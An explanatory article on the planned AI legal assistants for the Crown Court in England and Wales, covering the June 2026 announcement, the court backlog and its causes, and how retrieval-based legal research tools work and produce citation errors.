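# AI legal assistants for the Crown Court in England and Wales

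## What was announced in June 2026, and for which court

On 9 June 2026, David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, announced at London Tech Week that the Ministry of Justice plans to develop AI legal assistants for the Crown Court in England and Wales. The software would help legal professionals and court staff with legal research and the analysis of case papers, and ministers hope that cases will then reach trial sooner. The Crown Court's backlog of uncompleted cases, which official statistics call the open caseload, stood at nearly 81,000 by the time of the Ministry's 4 October press release, *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). Lammy announced two other AI tools alongside the assistants, one for scheduling trials and one for transcribing probation officers' meetings, and much of the press coverage did not distinguish between the three.

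### The court

The Crown Court tries the most serious criminal cases in England and Wales, usually with a jury. It is a single court, created in 1971, which sits at many centres, so the judges at Preston and the judges at Isleworth belong to the same institution. Most criminal cases never get that far. Magistrates' courts, which have no juries, hear the great majority, and only about 3 per cent of criminal trial cases go before a jury, according to Lammy, in *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, a speech of February 2026. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts and prosecutors, and the plan does not reach them. (Northern Ireland has a Crown Court too, but it is a different court.)

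HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), an agency of the ministry, runs the courts and employs their staff. The judges are independent of the agency and of ministers, and answer to their head, the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr of Walton-on-the-Hill. The government funds the court's capacity in sitting days, each of which is one day of hearings before a judge in one courtroom. It removed the cap on sitting days for the financial year that began in April 2026.

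### One case, from charge to verdict

Suppose police arrest a man after a stabbing outside a pub. A prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions, reads the police file and decides to charge the man with wounding with intent. Like almost every defendant, he first appears in a magistrates' court, possibly by video link from the police station if he is in custody. The magistrates cannot try a charge this serious. They decide whether he gets bail and send the case to the Crown Court, along with a Better Case Management form that records the likely plea and the points in dispute. For less serious offences, such as many burglaries, either court can try the case, and a defendant has been able to insist on a jury. The government's Courts and Tribunals Bill would give the courts the final say, as the Ministry of Justice explained in October.

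The man next comes before a Crown Court judge at the plea and trial preparation hearing (PTPH), which he would ordinarily attend in person. A clerk reads out the charge and he pleads guilty or not guilty. His barrister can ask the judge in advance what sentence would follow a guilty plea. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, recommended that judges indicate the sentence whether or not the defence asks. He made the recommendation in his Independent Review of the Criminal Courts (the Leveson review), published in two parts in July 2025 and February 2026. The Judiciary of England and Wales rejected it in its *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), saying that some defendants might feel pushed into a guilty plea they would not otherwise enter.

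If the man pleads guilty, the judge only has to sentence him. If he pleads not guilty, the judge goes through the PTPH form with both sides, establishes what they disagree about and which witnesses must attend, sets deadlines, and fixes a date or period for the trial.

Months of preparation follow, sometimes well over a year. The prosecution serves the rest of its evidence and discloses unused material that could help the defence, and the defence sets out its case in reply. The amount of material can be enormous, and Lammy spoke of single cases with tens of thousands of messages and images, plus hours of video. The AI legal assistants would do some of the work of reading this material and finding the relevant law. Court staff chase the deadlines. Some centres have tried case co-ordinators, specialist staff with delegated powers to grant an extension or approve a video link. The ministry is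 now paying for them in every centre.

Listing means deciding when, where and before which judge the court will hear a case. Judges are responsible for it and carry it out with court staff known as listing officers. Practice has varied considerably between court centres, so the Leveson review asked for common rules. In response, the judges wrote the National Listing Framework, which the judiciary published on 6 July 2026 and which came into force on 1 October.

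Under the framework, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales, the court publishes an advance list four weeks before the trial week. A week later, court staff hold a case progression meeting with the CPS and the Witness Care Unit, which supports witnesses. They review the cases due in the trial week, using the certificates of trial readiness and anything the defence has sent in. A case is trial-ready when its evidence, witnesses, lawyers and defendant are in place for the trial to start on its date. The court publishes a firm list two weeks before the trial week.

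At the trial, the prosecution barrister calls witnesses and the defence barrister cross-examines them. The judge rules on questions of law and directs the jury, the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty, and the judge sentences him if he is. Many trials do not start as planned. If the defendant changes his plea to guilty on the morning of the trial, or the prosecution drops the case, the trial is no longer needed and the courtroom may stand empty. Lawyers call this a cracked trial. If a witness fails to appear and the judge has to postpone the trial, it is called an ineffective trial, and the listing officer must find another date. Leveson wrote in *Overview from Sir Brian Leveson* that some defendants seek to delay their trial, and that those prepared to admit guilt have less incentive to do so early.

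### The announcement of 9 June

The Ministry of Justice's own text is a short press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*. In its opening line, the ministry says the government is piloting AI in the Crown Court, but the present tense fits only one of the products the release goes on to describe.

The AI legal assistants were only a plan. The ministry wrote that they were "to be developed and tested" with "the UK's top legal experts and leading AI developers" as partners. They would support legal professionals with "routine casework, including research and case analysis". Elsewhere in the release, the ministry also lists "staff" as users, without saying which staff. The software would go through trials in controlled settings before anyone considered a rollout.

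The ministry named no supplier, gave no budget and set no date. The Law Gazette reported the same day that the timing and participants were unconfirmed, and that the ministry wanted the technology running as soon as possible but would put testing first. In February, more than three months before he announced the assistants, Lammy had promised over £12 million of extra funding for the coming financial year to expand the ministry's AI capabilities. He made the promise in a passage about the ministry's in-house Justice AI Unit and did not earmark any of the money for the assistants.

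The ministry also did not specify the technology. The assistants will very likely use a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in answer to a request, because research and case analysis are natural tasks for one. Language models are prone to hallucination, which means presenting false statements as fact. In legal work, they can invent court decisions or quotations, a problem that The Justice Gap's *Justice Secretary announces plans to integrate AI into Crown Courts* (2026) raised within two days of the announcement. In the speech *What a difference a year makes* (Judiciary of England and Wales), the Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, repeated his three rules for lawyers and judges who use these systems. They should understand what a language model is doing, keep private data out of public models, and check any output before relying on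 it.

At London Tech Week, Lammy said that the consequences of AI errors in criminal justice would be too grave to start with a national rollout, and that "you have to pilot, you have to test". Nation.Cymru's *AI court errors would be ‘too much for society to comprehend’*, which reported his appearance, also described an earlier AI error in British policing. A police report that helped to justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match at Aston Villa cited a previous game between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The reference was a false output from Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

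The listing tool was further along. The Ministry of Justice wrote that judges were "already planning to use" it to identify trial-ready cases and group similar hearings. Courts already group cases by hand. In what ministers call blitz courts, judges list similar cases, such as assaults on emergency workers, over a short period so that the right people are there.

The ministry did not name the tool in June. It is very probably J-AI, the "AI listing assistant for judges" that Lammy had announced in February. However, he described software that would flag cases needing the court's attention, estimate how long each would take and identify room for extra ones, and he did not mention grouping. "Planning to use" was also slightly out of date, since ministers had told Parliament in a written statement on 24 February that pilots had begun at Preston and Isleworth (UK Parliament, *Court Modernisation*,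 2026). The Judiciary of England and Wales was more guarded in July, describing its work with HMCTS as an effort "to explore the use of AI" in listing decisions.

Justice Transcribe, by contrast, was in everyday use. It records and transcribes conversations between probation officers and the offenders they supervise, and by June every probation officer in England and Wales had it. Judges in the Immigration and Asylum Tribunals, which do not hear criminal cases, were testing a similar tool for their notes. The release's only estimate of time saved, 18,750 calendar days a year, is for Justice Transcribe, not the legal assistants.

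The Law Gazette quoted Lammy as saying that the aim was "augmentation… not about AI making the judgment", and that nobody could replace the judge, the prosecutor or the defence lawyer. The Lady Chief Justice made a similar point to a House of Lords committee the next day, when she spoke of "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". Her examples were all listing tasks: identifying which cases are ready for trial, finding spare capacity at a court centre and perhaps, one day, predicting which cases will crack. The Law Gazette quoted nothing from her about an assistant for legal research.

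### How the coverage blurred it

The most common slip in news reports was about who would use the assistants. Scottish Legal News' *England*, a 9 June story whose headline also leaves out Wales, said judges would get them "to help prepare criminal cases". Nation.Cymru reported that judges and lawyers would use them. The ministry's text describes judges as the users of the listing tool and says any new software must meet their "high bar". Either passage could have led a hurried reader to think judges would use the assistants too. The reports may still turn out to be right. "Legal professionals" is a loose phrase, and Scottish Legal News attributed a comparison with "digital paralegals" to officials, so reporters may have had a briefing that went further than the release. But the ministry did not announce in writing that judges would have legal assistants.

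Reports also attributed the listing tool's work to the assistants. Scottish Legal News grouped finding trial-ready cases with legal research, and New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) described the assistants as helping with "case management, listing and administrative processes". The distinction matters because a mistake in legal research can put a false statement of law before a court, while a mistake in scheduling can leave a courtroom unused or keep a witness waiting. A successful test of one tool would be little evidence that the other works. The Ministry of Justice caused some of this confusion by calling the listing tool an "AI courts assistant" in an earlier press release, *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system*. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* distinguished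 between the two.

The ministry had committed to developing and testing the assistants, but had not promised that courts would ever use them. Nation.Cymru nevertheless wrote that they would be "rolled out to crown courts across the country". The New Law Journal also wrote that ministers would deploy them, though it added that the technology was "yet to be developed".

### From Lammy to Norris

The minister who made the announcement lost his job six weeks later. The main dates are these:

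- **24 February 2026:** Lammy, Justice Secretary since September 2025, gives his speech on the future of the courts at a Microsoft event in London. He announces the J-AI pilot and the National Listing Framework.
- **9 June:** He announces the AI legal assistants at London Tech Week.
- **20 July:** Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, dismisses Lammy and names Alex Norris in his place, as Legal Futures' *Norris takes over as Lord Chancellor as Reeves becomes AG* reported. Norris took the oath as Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary the next day, according to the Privy Council (2026).
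- **4 October:** Norris drops most of the government's plans for trials by judge alone.
- **12 October:** The government publishes its response to all 180 recommendations of the Leveson review.

Norris is now responsible for the plan for AI legal assistants, with Sarah Sackman KC as his minister for courts and legal services. Neither mentioned the plan in the press releases that accompanied the October decisions. On 4 October Sackman spoke of "using AI to support the listing of cases". On 12 October, in the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), the two ministers committed £17.4 million to first hearings by video link from police custody and up to £5 million to case co-ordinators.

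## Why Crown Court cases wait, and which delays software could shorten

Ministers justify the AI tools, the case co-ordinators and the Courts and Tribunals Bill by saying that the Crown Court has too many unfinished cases. The count first passed 80,000 at the end of December 2025, when the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) put it at 80,203, a figure the ministry has since revised to 80,462. By 30 June 2026 the backlog had reached 80,829, the latest count in the ministry's *Courts data* (2026), published on 24 September. The next count is due on 10 December. The ministry said in October that almost a third of the cases had been open for a year or more.

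The backlog was 38,341 cases at the end of 2019. It rose to 57,378 in the first year of Covid-19 and has grown every year since. Some of these cases are ordinary work in progress, and the ministry estimated that December's total equalled about eight months of completions. Waiting times are a better guide to how the backlog affects people. For defendants who pleaded not guilty and went before a jury, the median wait from the case's arrival at the Crown Court to the first main hearing rose from 27.1 weeks in late 2019 to 48.9 weeks in late 2025. Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* found that the worst-affected courts had trials listed for 2030.

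### Cases in and cases out

The backlog should change by the number of cases the court receives minus the number it completes. In 2025 the court received 120,693 cases and completed 114,490, a shortfall of about 6,200. The official figures never quite balance, because the ministry counts open cases directly instead of calculating them.

The gap was much smaller between April and June 2026, when the court received 28,234 cases and completed 27,837. Another 397 completions, a rise of 1.4 per cent, would have closed it. Halving the backlog in five years is a good deal harder. The court would have to keep up with new cases and also clear about 40,400 old ones over 20 quarters, or roughly 2,020 a quarter:

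28,234 + (80,829 ÷ 2 ÷ 20) ≈ 30,255 completions a quarter

That is 8.7 per cent more than the court completed from April to June, and it would have to keep up that rate for five years while receipts stayed flat. It worked at about this pace in 2016, when it completed 120,135 cases, or about 30,000 a quarter, but violent and sexual offences made up less of its workload then.

Basing the calculation on a single quarter makes the required rise in completions look smaller. On the totals for 2025, completions would have to rise by 5.4 per cent to stop the backlog growing and by 12.4 per cent to halve it in five years. The gap between receipts and completions has narrowed since then because fewer cases arrived. In April to June, receipts were 6 per cent below their quarterly average for 2025, and completions were almost 3 per cent below theirs.

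The backlog fell to 80,061 in the first three months of 2026. This was the first quarterly fall since 2023, according to the Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026). Sackman, the courts minister, said that at this pace it could take "nearly 300 years" to return to pre-pandemic levels, as reported in Black Country Radio's *courts backlog could take 300 years to clear minister warns*. On the figures as first published, the backlog fell by 142 cases in the quarter. At that rate, the return would take nearly 300 quarters, or a little over 70 years. She may have been using a revised figure for December, or someone may have confused quarters with years. The backlog rose again in the next quarter.

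Most completed cases never reach a jury. In the last quarter of 2025, 61 per cent of defendants who entered a plea pleaded guilty to every charge, and 20 per cent went to a jury trial after pleading not guilty. But a case that goes to a contested jury trial needs 17 hours of hearings on average, compared with 3.3 hours for all cases. (The ministry's bulletin gives the first figure in weeks, which must be an error.) The number of cases the court completes therefore depends heavily on how many long trials it has to hold, as well as on how efficiently it holds them.

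### What slowed the court down

Leveson and the Lady Chief Justice both put lack of money first among the causes of delay. In the Judiciary of England and Wales response of July 2026, she named "sustained underinvestment" over many years as the most significant cause. Leveson noted that the Ministry of Justice's day-to-day spending in 2025/26 was set to be 14 per cent lower in real terms than in 2007/08. He traced the effects through the whole system. Governments cut police numbers and then raised them again, which led to many inexperienced investigators and more prosecutions. Legal aid, the public money that pays most criminal defence lawyers, effectively shrank. Solicitors and barristers are leaving criminal work, some for better-paid fields, and barristers went on strike over fees in 2022.

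Trials have also become longer. Leveson pointed to decades of added procedural protections, which he considered valuable but time-consuming, and to the mass of phone and other digital material that someone has to analyse and present in court. The mix of cases has shifted towards violent and sexual offences, which grew from 33 per cent of the backlog in 2019 to 46 per cent in 2024, according to *Productivity in the Crown Court* (Domínguez, Tomlinson and Zaranko, 2025), a paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute. A case involving a sexual offence took 8.5 hours of hearings on average, compared with 3.1 hours for all cases.

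Domínguez and colleagues also measured how many cases the court completed per sitting day. The figure fell from 1.16 in 2019–20 to 0.90 in 2022–23, then recovered to 1.05 in the last nine months of 2024. They estimated that the court would have completed 78,000 more cases between 2021 and 2024 if it had kept up its 2019–20 rate, enough on paper to clear the backlog. They weighted each type of case by the hearing time it had needed before the pandemic, and found that harder cases explained only about a third of the shortfall. On that weighted measure, the court had returned to its old productivity by the end of 2024, but the backlog was still growing.

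The number of sitting days rose by 29 per cent between 2019 and 2024, but the number of completed cases rose by only 17 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the government paid for more days in court without a matching increase in the other things a trial needs, such as lawyers and a well-prepared prosecution file. Judges also heard cases for less of each sitting day, an average of 3.3 hours in 2024–25 compared with 3.9 hours in 2019–20.

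Delay also causes more delay, because it weakens the incentive to plead guilty early. Leveson wrote that some defendants hope the victim or a witness will give up in the meantime. The average number of hearings before a guilty plea rose from 1.9 in 2019 to 2.3 in 2024.

### Trials that fail on the day

The Crown Court listed 7,766 trials between April and June 2026. According to the Ministry of Justice, 44 per cent started as planned, 31 per cent cracked and 25 per cent were ineffective. In 2019 the shares were 50, 34 and 16 per cent, so the fall in the share of trials starting as planned is entirely due to the rise in ineffective trials.

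The most common reason for ineffective trials is overlisting, which accounted for 26 per cent of them in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. Courts deliberately list more trials than they can hear, so that another is ready if the first one cracks (is resolved without a trial). When none cracks, they have to postpone a trial. Absent defendants accounted for another 11 per cent of ineffective trials and an unready prosecution for 10 per cent. Courts took a record 5,788 further trials off the list before their date in the same quarter. A third of those were removed because the defendant had changed their plea to guilty, and 14 per cent because the court expected to run out of time.

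Domínguez and colleagues compared the reasons recorded in 2019 and 2024. The table groups their figures. Its last column is a judgement based on what the ministry has said its AI tools would do.

| Why the trial could not go ahead | 2019 | 2024 | Could the planned AI tools help? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Overlisting, or another case over-ran | 947 | 1,881 | Possibly, through better scheduling |
| Prosecution or defence not ready | 642 | 1,375 | Possibly, where preparation time was short |
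| Advocate busy in another trial | 12 | 377 | Possibly, if the court saw the clash in time |
| Advocate failed to attend | 59 | 758 | No |
| Defendant absent, ill or unfit | 883 | 1,404 | No |
| Defendant not brought from prison | 74 | 186 | No |
| Other | 1,305 | 1,841 | Unclear |
| **All ineffective trials** | **3,922** | **7,822** | |

The AI legal assistants are mainly relevant to the second row, since they would help with research and reading. That row covered 1,375 trials in 2024, about 18 per cent of the total. Reading time was probably not always the problem in these trials. Domínguez and colleagues suggested that inexperienced police officers may have contributed to the rise in unready prosecutions, and an assistant could not make up for a witness statement that the police had not taken.

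Scheduling problems account for more trials, 2,258 across the first and third rows, and the listing tool would handle them. But when an overlisted trial doesn't go ahead, the courtroom is usually busy with another one. Sending fewer people home would spare witnesses and lawyers a wasted journey without necessarily increasing the number of completed cases.

About 30 per cent of ineffective trials in 2024 had causes that neither tool could address. For example, traffic makes defendants late for city-centre courts, so Leveson recommended letting prison vans use bus lanes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *135 recommendations in second Leveson report*. Webster highlighted in a summary of Leveson's findings that building defects have put some courtrooms out of use.

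If legal assistants had prevented all 1,375 failures of preparation in 2024, completions would have risen by roughly 1.2 per cent at most. This assumes that each of those trials would have produced a completion that the court would otherwise not have reached that year. Preventing the scheduling failures as well would have brought the rise to 3.2 per cent, and preventing every ineffective trial would have brought it to 6.8 per cent. Halving the backlog in five years requires a rise of 8.7 per cent, even on the more favourable of the two calculations.

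The true gain would be smaller because many ineffective trials are rescheduled and finish within the same year. Domínguez and colleagues used the same assumption to set an upper limit on the damage from the rise in ineffective trials, and found it "quite modest" outside the year of the barristers' strike. They see ineffective trials more as a symptom of a struggling system than as a cause of its low output.

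This ceiling leaves out two other ways an assistant could help. It might shorten trials by helping lawyers to agree facts and drop weak points beforehand. It might also bring guilty pleas forward, if a defence lawyer could read the evidence sooner and give firm advice at the start. There is little evidence for the second so far. Leveson wanted to pilot a later plea hearing, so that defendants had time to take proper advice before it. The Judiciary of England and Wales replied that it had seen no reliable evidence that a delay would produce more guilty pleas, and that the existing timetable was long enough if both sides did what the rules already require. Faster reading might work where a later hearing would not, but it would not give defendants who are better off waiting a reason to plead sooner.

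### Whether saved hours become finished trials

Suppose an AI assistant cuts a barrister's preparation for a five-day trial from two working days to one. (The numbers are invented.) If the court is short of courtrooms or judges, that trial and the next one still start on the same dates as before. The barrister has gained a day and may be better prepared, but the backlog is no smaller.

The saved day of preparation is worth more when a courtroom is empty for lack of a barrister. The trial itself would still take five days, but the same barrister could do one every six working days instead of every seven, which is about 17 per cent more trials. That is the best case, because it requires the next trial to be ready on time and the barrister to spend the saved day on another criminal case rather than resting or doing better-paid work. Many barristers also prepare in the evenings and at weekends,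 and saving that time would not free them to appear in court.

Much depends on which resource is scarcest, and the evidence suggests it is lawyers. In 2019, 71 trials were ineffective because an advocate failed to turn up or was busy in another trial. In 2024, when there was no strike, the number was 1,135. Domínguez and colleagues reported that a shortage of judges had probably been the main limit in earlier years, but that ministry officials no longer thought so by 2025. They warned that extra judges and courtrooms might achieve little without more money for things like legal aid. Consistent with this, the Judiciary of England and Wales was not persuaded that longer court days were workable or would reduce the backlog, and wanted any such plan to consider the effect on the lawyers and agencies who would have to keep up.

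The strongest argument for the legal assistants is that, if the court lacks lawyers' time, a tool that saves it would address the shortage directly and could arrive sooner than new lawyers. Leveson cautioned that it takes years to attract young lawyers to criminal work and give them enough experience. The argument is weaker in a court centre where the roof leaks or the cells are short of staff. We also don't know from it how many hours a tool would save, or whose. An hour saved for a court official who then chases a late prosecution file might reduce the backlog more than an hour saved for a barrister whose trial is a year away.

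### The other changes under way

The court is also changing in other ways, some of them much larger than anything the ministry has promised from AI. With the cap on sitting days removed, the Crown Court can hear as many cases in 2026/27 as its judges, lawyers and buildings can manage. But Lammy (2026) told Parliament in February that backlogs would keep rising even with record funding and no cap. At about the same time, the Ministry of Justice projected that the backlog would reach 113,000 cases by 2029 with the extra investment alone, and more than 200,000 by 2035 with no action. Those projections assume that demand keeps growing, and they will be far too high if the number of new cases stays as low as it was in the spring of 2026.

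Lawyers are also getting more money. *Criminal Proceedings* (Sackman, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, lists up to £34 million a year for criminal legal aid advocates and £92 million a year for solicitors' fees. The Ministry of Justice says there is now a way to transfer cases digitally to judges elsewhere in the country, in addition to the case co-ordinators, the National Listing Framework and the blitz courts. The video-link first hearings will begin as a pilot in at least four police force areas. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, favours intensive listing and prosecutors who take charge of their cases early, and says both have already reduced backlogs.

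The Courts and Tribunals Bill would reduce the number of cases that reach the Crown Court. In its original form, it also allowed a judge to sit without a jury in cases likely to end in a sentence of under three years. The ministry claimed that the whole package would free 27,000 sitting days a year and cut demand on the court's time by almost 20 per cent. Alex Norris dropped the general judge-alone trials in October because, he said, they would have been "complicated to implement" and would have slowed the rest of the package (Lithgow, 2026, *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*). He still expects the backlog to start falling before the next general election.

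The retreat may lose less court time than the political row suggested. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had estimated that judge-only trials would save less than 2 per cent of the Crown Court's time, according to Solicitor News' *Judge-only trials would save just 2% of crown court time, IFG warns* (2026). The Bill still includes powers for magistrates to pass longer sentences, judge-alone trials for complex fraud, and a final say for the courts over where a case is heard. The first and last of these would send more work to the magistrates' courts, which had 380,230 open cases in June, about 15,000 more than six months earlier.

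All this will make it hard to say what AI has contributed. In its most hopeful projection, the ministry assumed that efficiency gains would reach about 5 per cent by 2028/29 and 10 per cent by 2030/31. It listed six measures that might produce them, including the AI listing assistant but not the legal assistants, and gave no separate estimate for any. A simple before-and-after comparison at the courts piloting the listing tool could easily mislead, because backlogs were already changing differently across regions. Preston is in the North West, the only region where the backlog fell during 2025, before ministers had announced any pilot, while Isleworth is in London, where it grew by 21 per cent.

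Lawyers' organisations fear that technology will distract ministers from the basics. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, called for "sustained financial investment and system‑wide reform" in *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026). In an earlier statement, *Swift and fair justice denied by record court backlogs*, it said there were "no quick fixes" and blamed empty courtrooms and prisoners arriving late, problems that a research assistant would not fix. Software can add to what lawyers and court staff do, but it cannot replace those who have left. The government says it is paying for both the basics and technology. Sackman described the policy as "investment, efficiency and reform", and the sums partly support her description. The new legal aid money is up to £126 million a year, about ten times the £12 million that Lammy promised for the ministry's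 AI work.

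## How an AI assistant does legal research, and how it goes wrong

When the Ministry of Justice announced the AI legal assistants, it did not name a database of law or a method of checking answers. *The Use of Generative AI in the UK Criminal Justice Court System* (2026), an overview from Furnival Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, mentions a government pilot of a "knowledge retrieval assistant" that can search hundreds of documents in seconds, but does not link that pilot to the Crown Court plan.

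Most specialist legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a store of legal texts and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from those passages and cites them. A ministry that wanted answers tied to real law would probably choose this design too.

### One question, step by step

Take a question from the High Court's *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026), an extradition appeal. A Romanian court had sentenced a woman to three months in prison for each of two offences of selling fireworks without a licence, and merged the sentences into a single term of four months. Only one of the sales, a box of 20 firecrackers, would have been a crime in England. Under the Extradition Act 2003, an English court can send a convicted person back only if the foreign court imposed at least four months "in respect of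 the conduct". Does her sentence count as four months or three? (Extradition cases start before a district judge, not in the Crown Court. But a barrister who wanted to know whether a jury may hear about a defendant's previous convictions would use a research tool in the same way.)

The software first turns the question into a search. A keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. A semantic search converts the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the lawyer types "merged sentence" and the leading judgment refers to "the sentence for the conduct taken as a whole", a keyword search may rank that judgment low. A semantic search has a better chance of finding it, but may also return irrelevant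 cases about merged sentences. Some systems have a language model expand the question before they search. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding legal reasoning to the question in this way improved the results.

The store contains statutes and judgments, which the developers have cut into short passages. For the public defenders' office in New Jersey, Stammbach and colleagues split about 3,400 documents into 140,000 paragraphs. For the fireworks question, a good search would return section 65 of the 2003 Act, which contains the four-month rule, and the version of section 10 that applies to people convicted of several offences. It would also return *Pilecki v Poland*, in which the House of Lords held that the judge need only ask whether the sentence for the conduct as a whole is at least four months.

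The language model then receives the question and the passages, usually with an instruction to rely only on those passages, and writes the answer. Here the right answer is that the court can extradite her, because the whole sentence was four months and the Romanian court decides how much of it she serves. The High Court reached that conclusion in July 2026 and dismissed her appeal.

Finally, the software attaches a citation to each statement, ideally with a link to the exact paragraph. A lawyer or a second program can then check whether the case exists, whether its name matches its reference number, whether the quoted words appear in it, whether the case supports the statement, and whether it is still good law. A computer can do the first three checks by matching text, but the last two require an understanding of the law.

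### Four kinds of error

The best-known error is an invented case. A language model working from memory produces text that is likely to come next, which in a legal argument can be a plausible name for a case that doesn't exist. In the fireworks appeal, the prosecution's written submissions cited two nonexistent cases, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, as having followed *Pilecki*. Both citations had proper-looking reference numbers.

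A model can also cite a real case for a point the case does not support. The woman's lawyers argued that a 2012 Supreme Court decision about Julian Assange had undermined *Pilecki*, but the judge held that *Pilecki* is still binding. An assistant that wrote "the Supreme Court overruled *Pilecki* in *Assange*" would be wrong, even though both cases are real. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes errors of this kind in which a model has been given the authoritative text but still distorts or overgeneralises what it says.

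The next error is relying on law that does not apply, because a later court has overruled it or because it comes from another country. The text of a judgment does not show whether a later court overruled it. Stammbach and colleagues considered giving the public defenders a search of all American case law but decided against it, partly because higher courts reverse about 7.8 per cent of lower-court decisions. They describe detecting overturned cases automatically as an unsolved research problem, although commercial databases do flag such cases. Sources also differ in weight. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a blog post, a dissenting judgment and a statute cannot support the same kind of claim, even if all three are real.

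An error is hardest to notice when the search has missed a relevant case. Suppose the search returned section 65 but not *Pilecki*. The model could conclude that the woman must go free because the only extraditable offence carried three months, less than the four required. The citations would be real and the quotations accurate, so a lawyer who read only the cited passages would find nothing wrong. The lawyer would have to search again to discover the mistake.

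Retrieval helps most with invented cases, because the model can copy a citation from a retrieved passage instead of composing one, and the software can reject any citation that is not in the store. A simple lookup like this cannot catch the other errors. Retrieval can also lead to a wrong citation if the right case is missing from the store and the model cites the closest one available.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested how often AI models choose a wrong answer when none of the options is right. The test used 5,314 extracts from American judgments, each citing an earlier case with the description of its ruling blanked out. The model had to choose the right description from a list. For 1,670 of the extracts, Demir replaced the right description in the list with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six text-generating models chose a wrong description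 in 38 to 86 per cent of those extracts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and the much older GPT-4o-mini did worst. All six were cheap models, and those with adjustable reasoning ran on a low setting, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

Demir also tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong description in 30 per cent of the altered extracts, but it declined to answer 26 per cent of the questions that did have a right answer. None of the text-generating models declined more than 8 per cent of those questions. Accepting an answer only when a model of each type agreed halved the number of wrong citations, though a person then had to review the cases where the models disagreed.

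### Error rates, old and new

In 2024, researchers at Stanford University tested the AI research tools of two big legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17 per cent of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so more than 34 per cent of the time. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes an error rate of 43 per cent for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval therefore removed roughly a fifth to three-fifths of the errors. The models behind those products are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

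The rate of invented cases has fallen a long way since the first chatbots, but not steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT up to late 2025. They looked up the models' case citations, of which there were more than 8,000, and counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. About 25 per cent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.2 per cent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives a lawyer more to check.

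A second AI system can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84 per cent of the errors, including 83 per cent of the misdescribed rulings but only 53 per cent of the wrong page references. But its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55 per cent, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Some of its failures occurred because it lacked access to legal databases.

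*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested retrieval systems that combined two search methods with four language models, using 317 questions about the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The best combination, GPT-5 with keyword search, made at least one unsupported or false claim in 20 per cent of its answers on data protection and 8 per cent of those on the civil code. The worst, which used a small Llama model, did so in nearly half its answers. The search method also mattered. With semantic search, GPT-5's rate on data protection rose from 20 to 36 per cent. Questions that contained a false assumption were especially likely to produce errors.

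The same system can look much safer if one counts claims instead of answers. Only 1.5 per cent of the claims that GPT-5 with keyword search made about data protection were unsupported or false, but an average answer contained about 18 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the share of answers with at least one error would be:

1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 24 per cent

The measured figure was 20 per cent. The paper's results call for some caution, because for this combination on the civil code its stricter count is 16.6 per cent and its broader count is 8.3 per cent. The stricter count includes only claims that the evidence contradicts, so it should never exceed the broader one.

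Some of the worst results come from criminal defence work. Experienced public defenders in New Jersey loaded relevant legal briefs into NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a set of documents, and asked it 100 questions. Stammbach and colleagues report that 66 per cent of the answers had problems, including invented citations, padding and missed legal nuance. In a separate test of search alone, the best model's top five results contained on average only 37 per cent of the relevant paragraphs, which suggests that these tools often miss relevant material. The defenders' office settled on a tool that finds passages in the office's past briefs and uses a language model only to summarise them.

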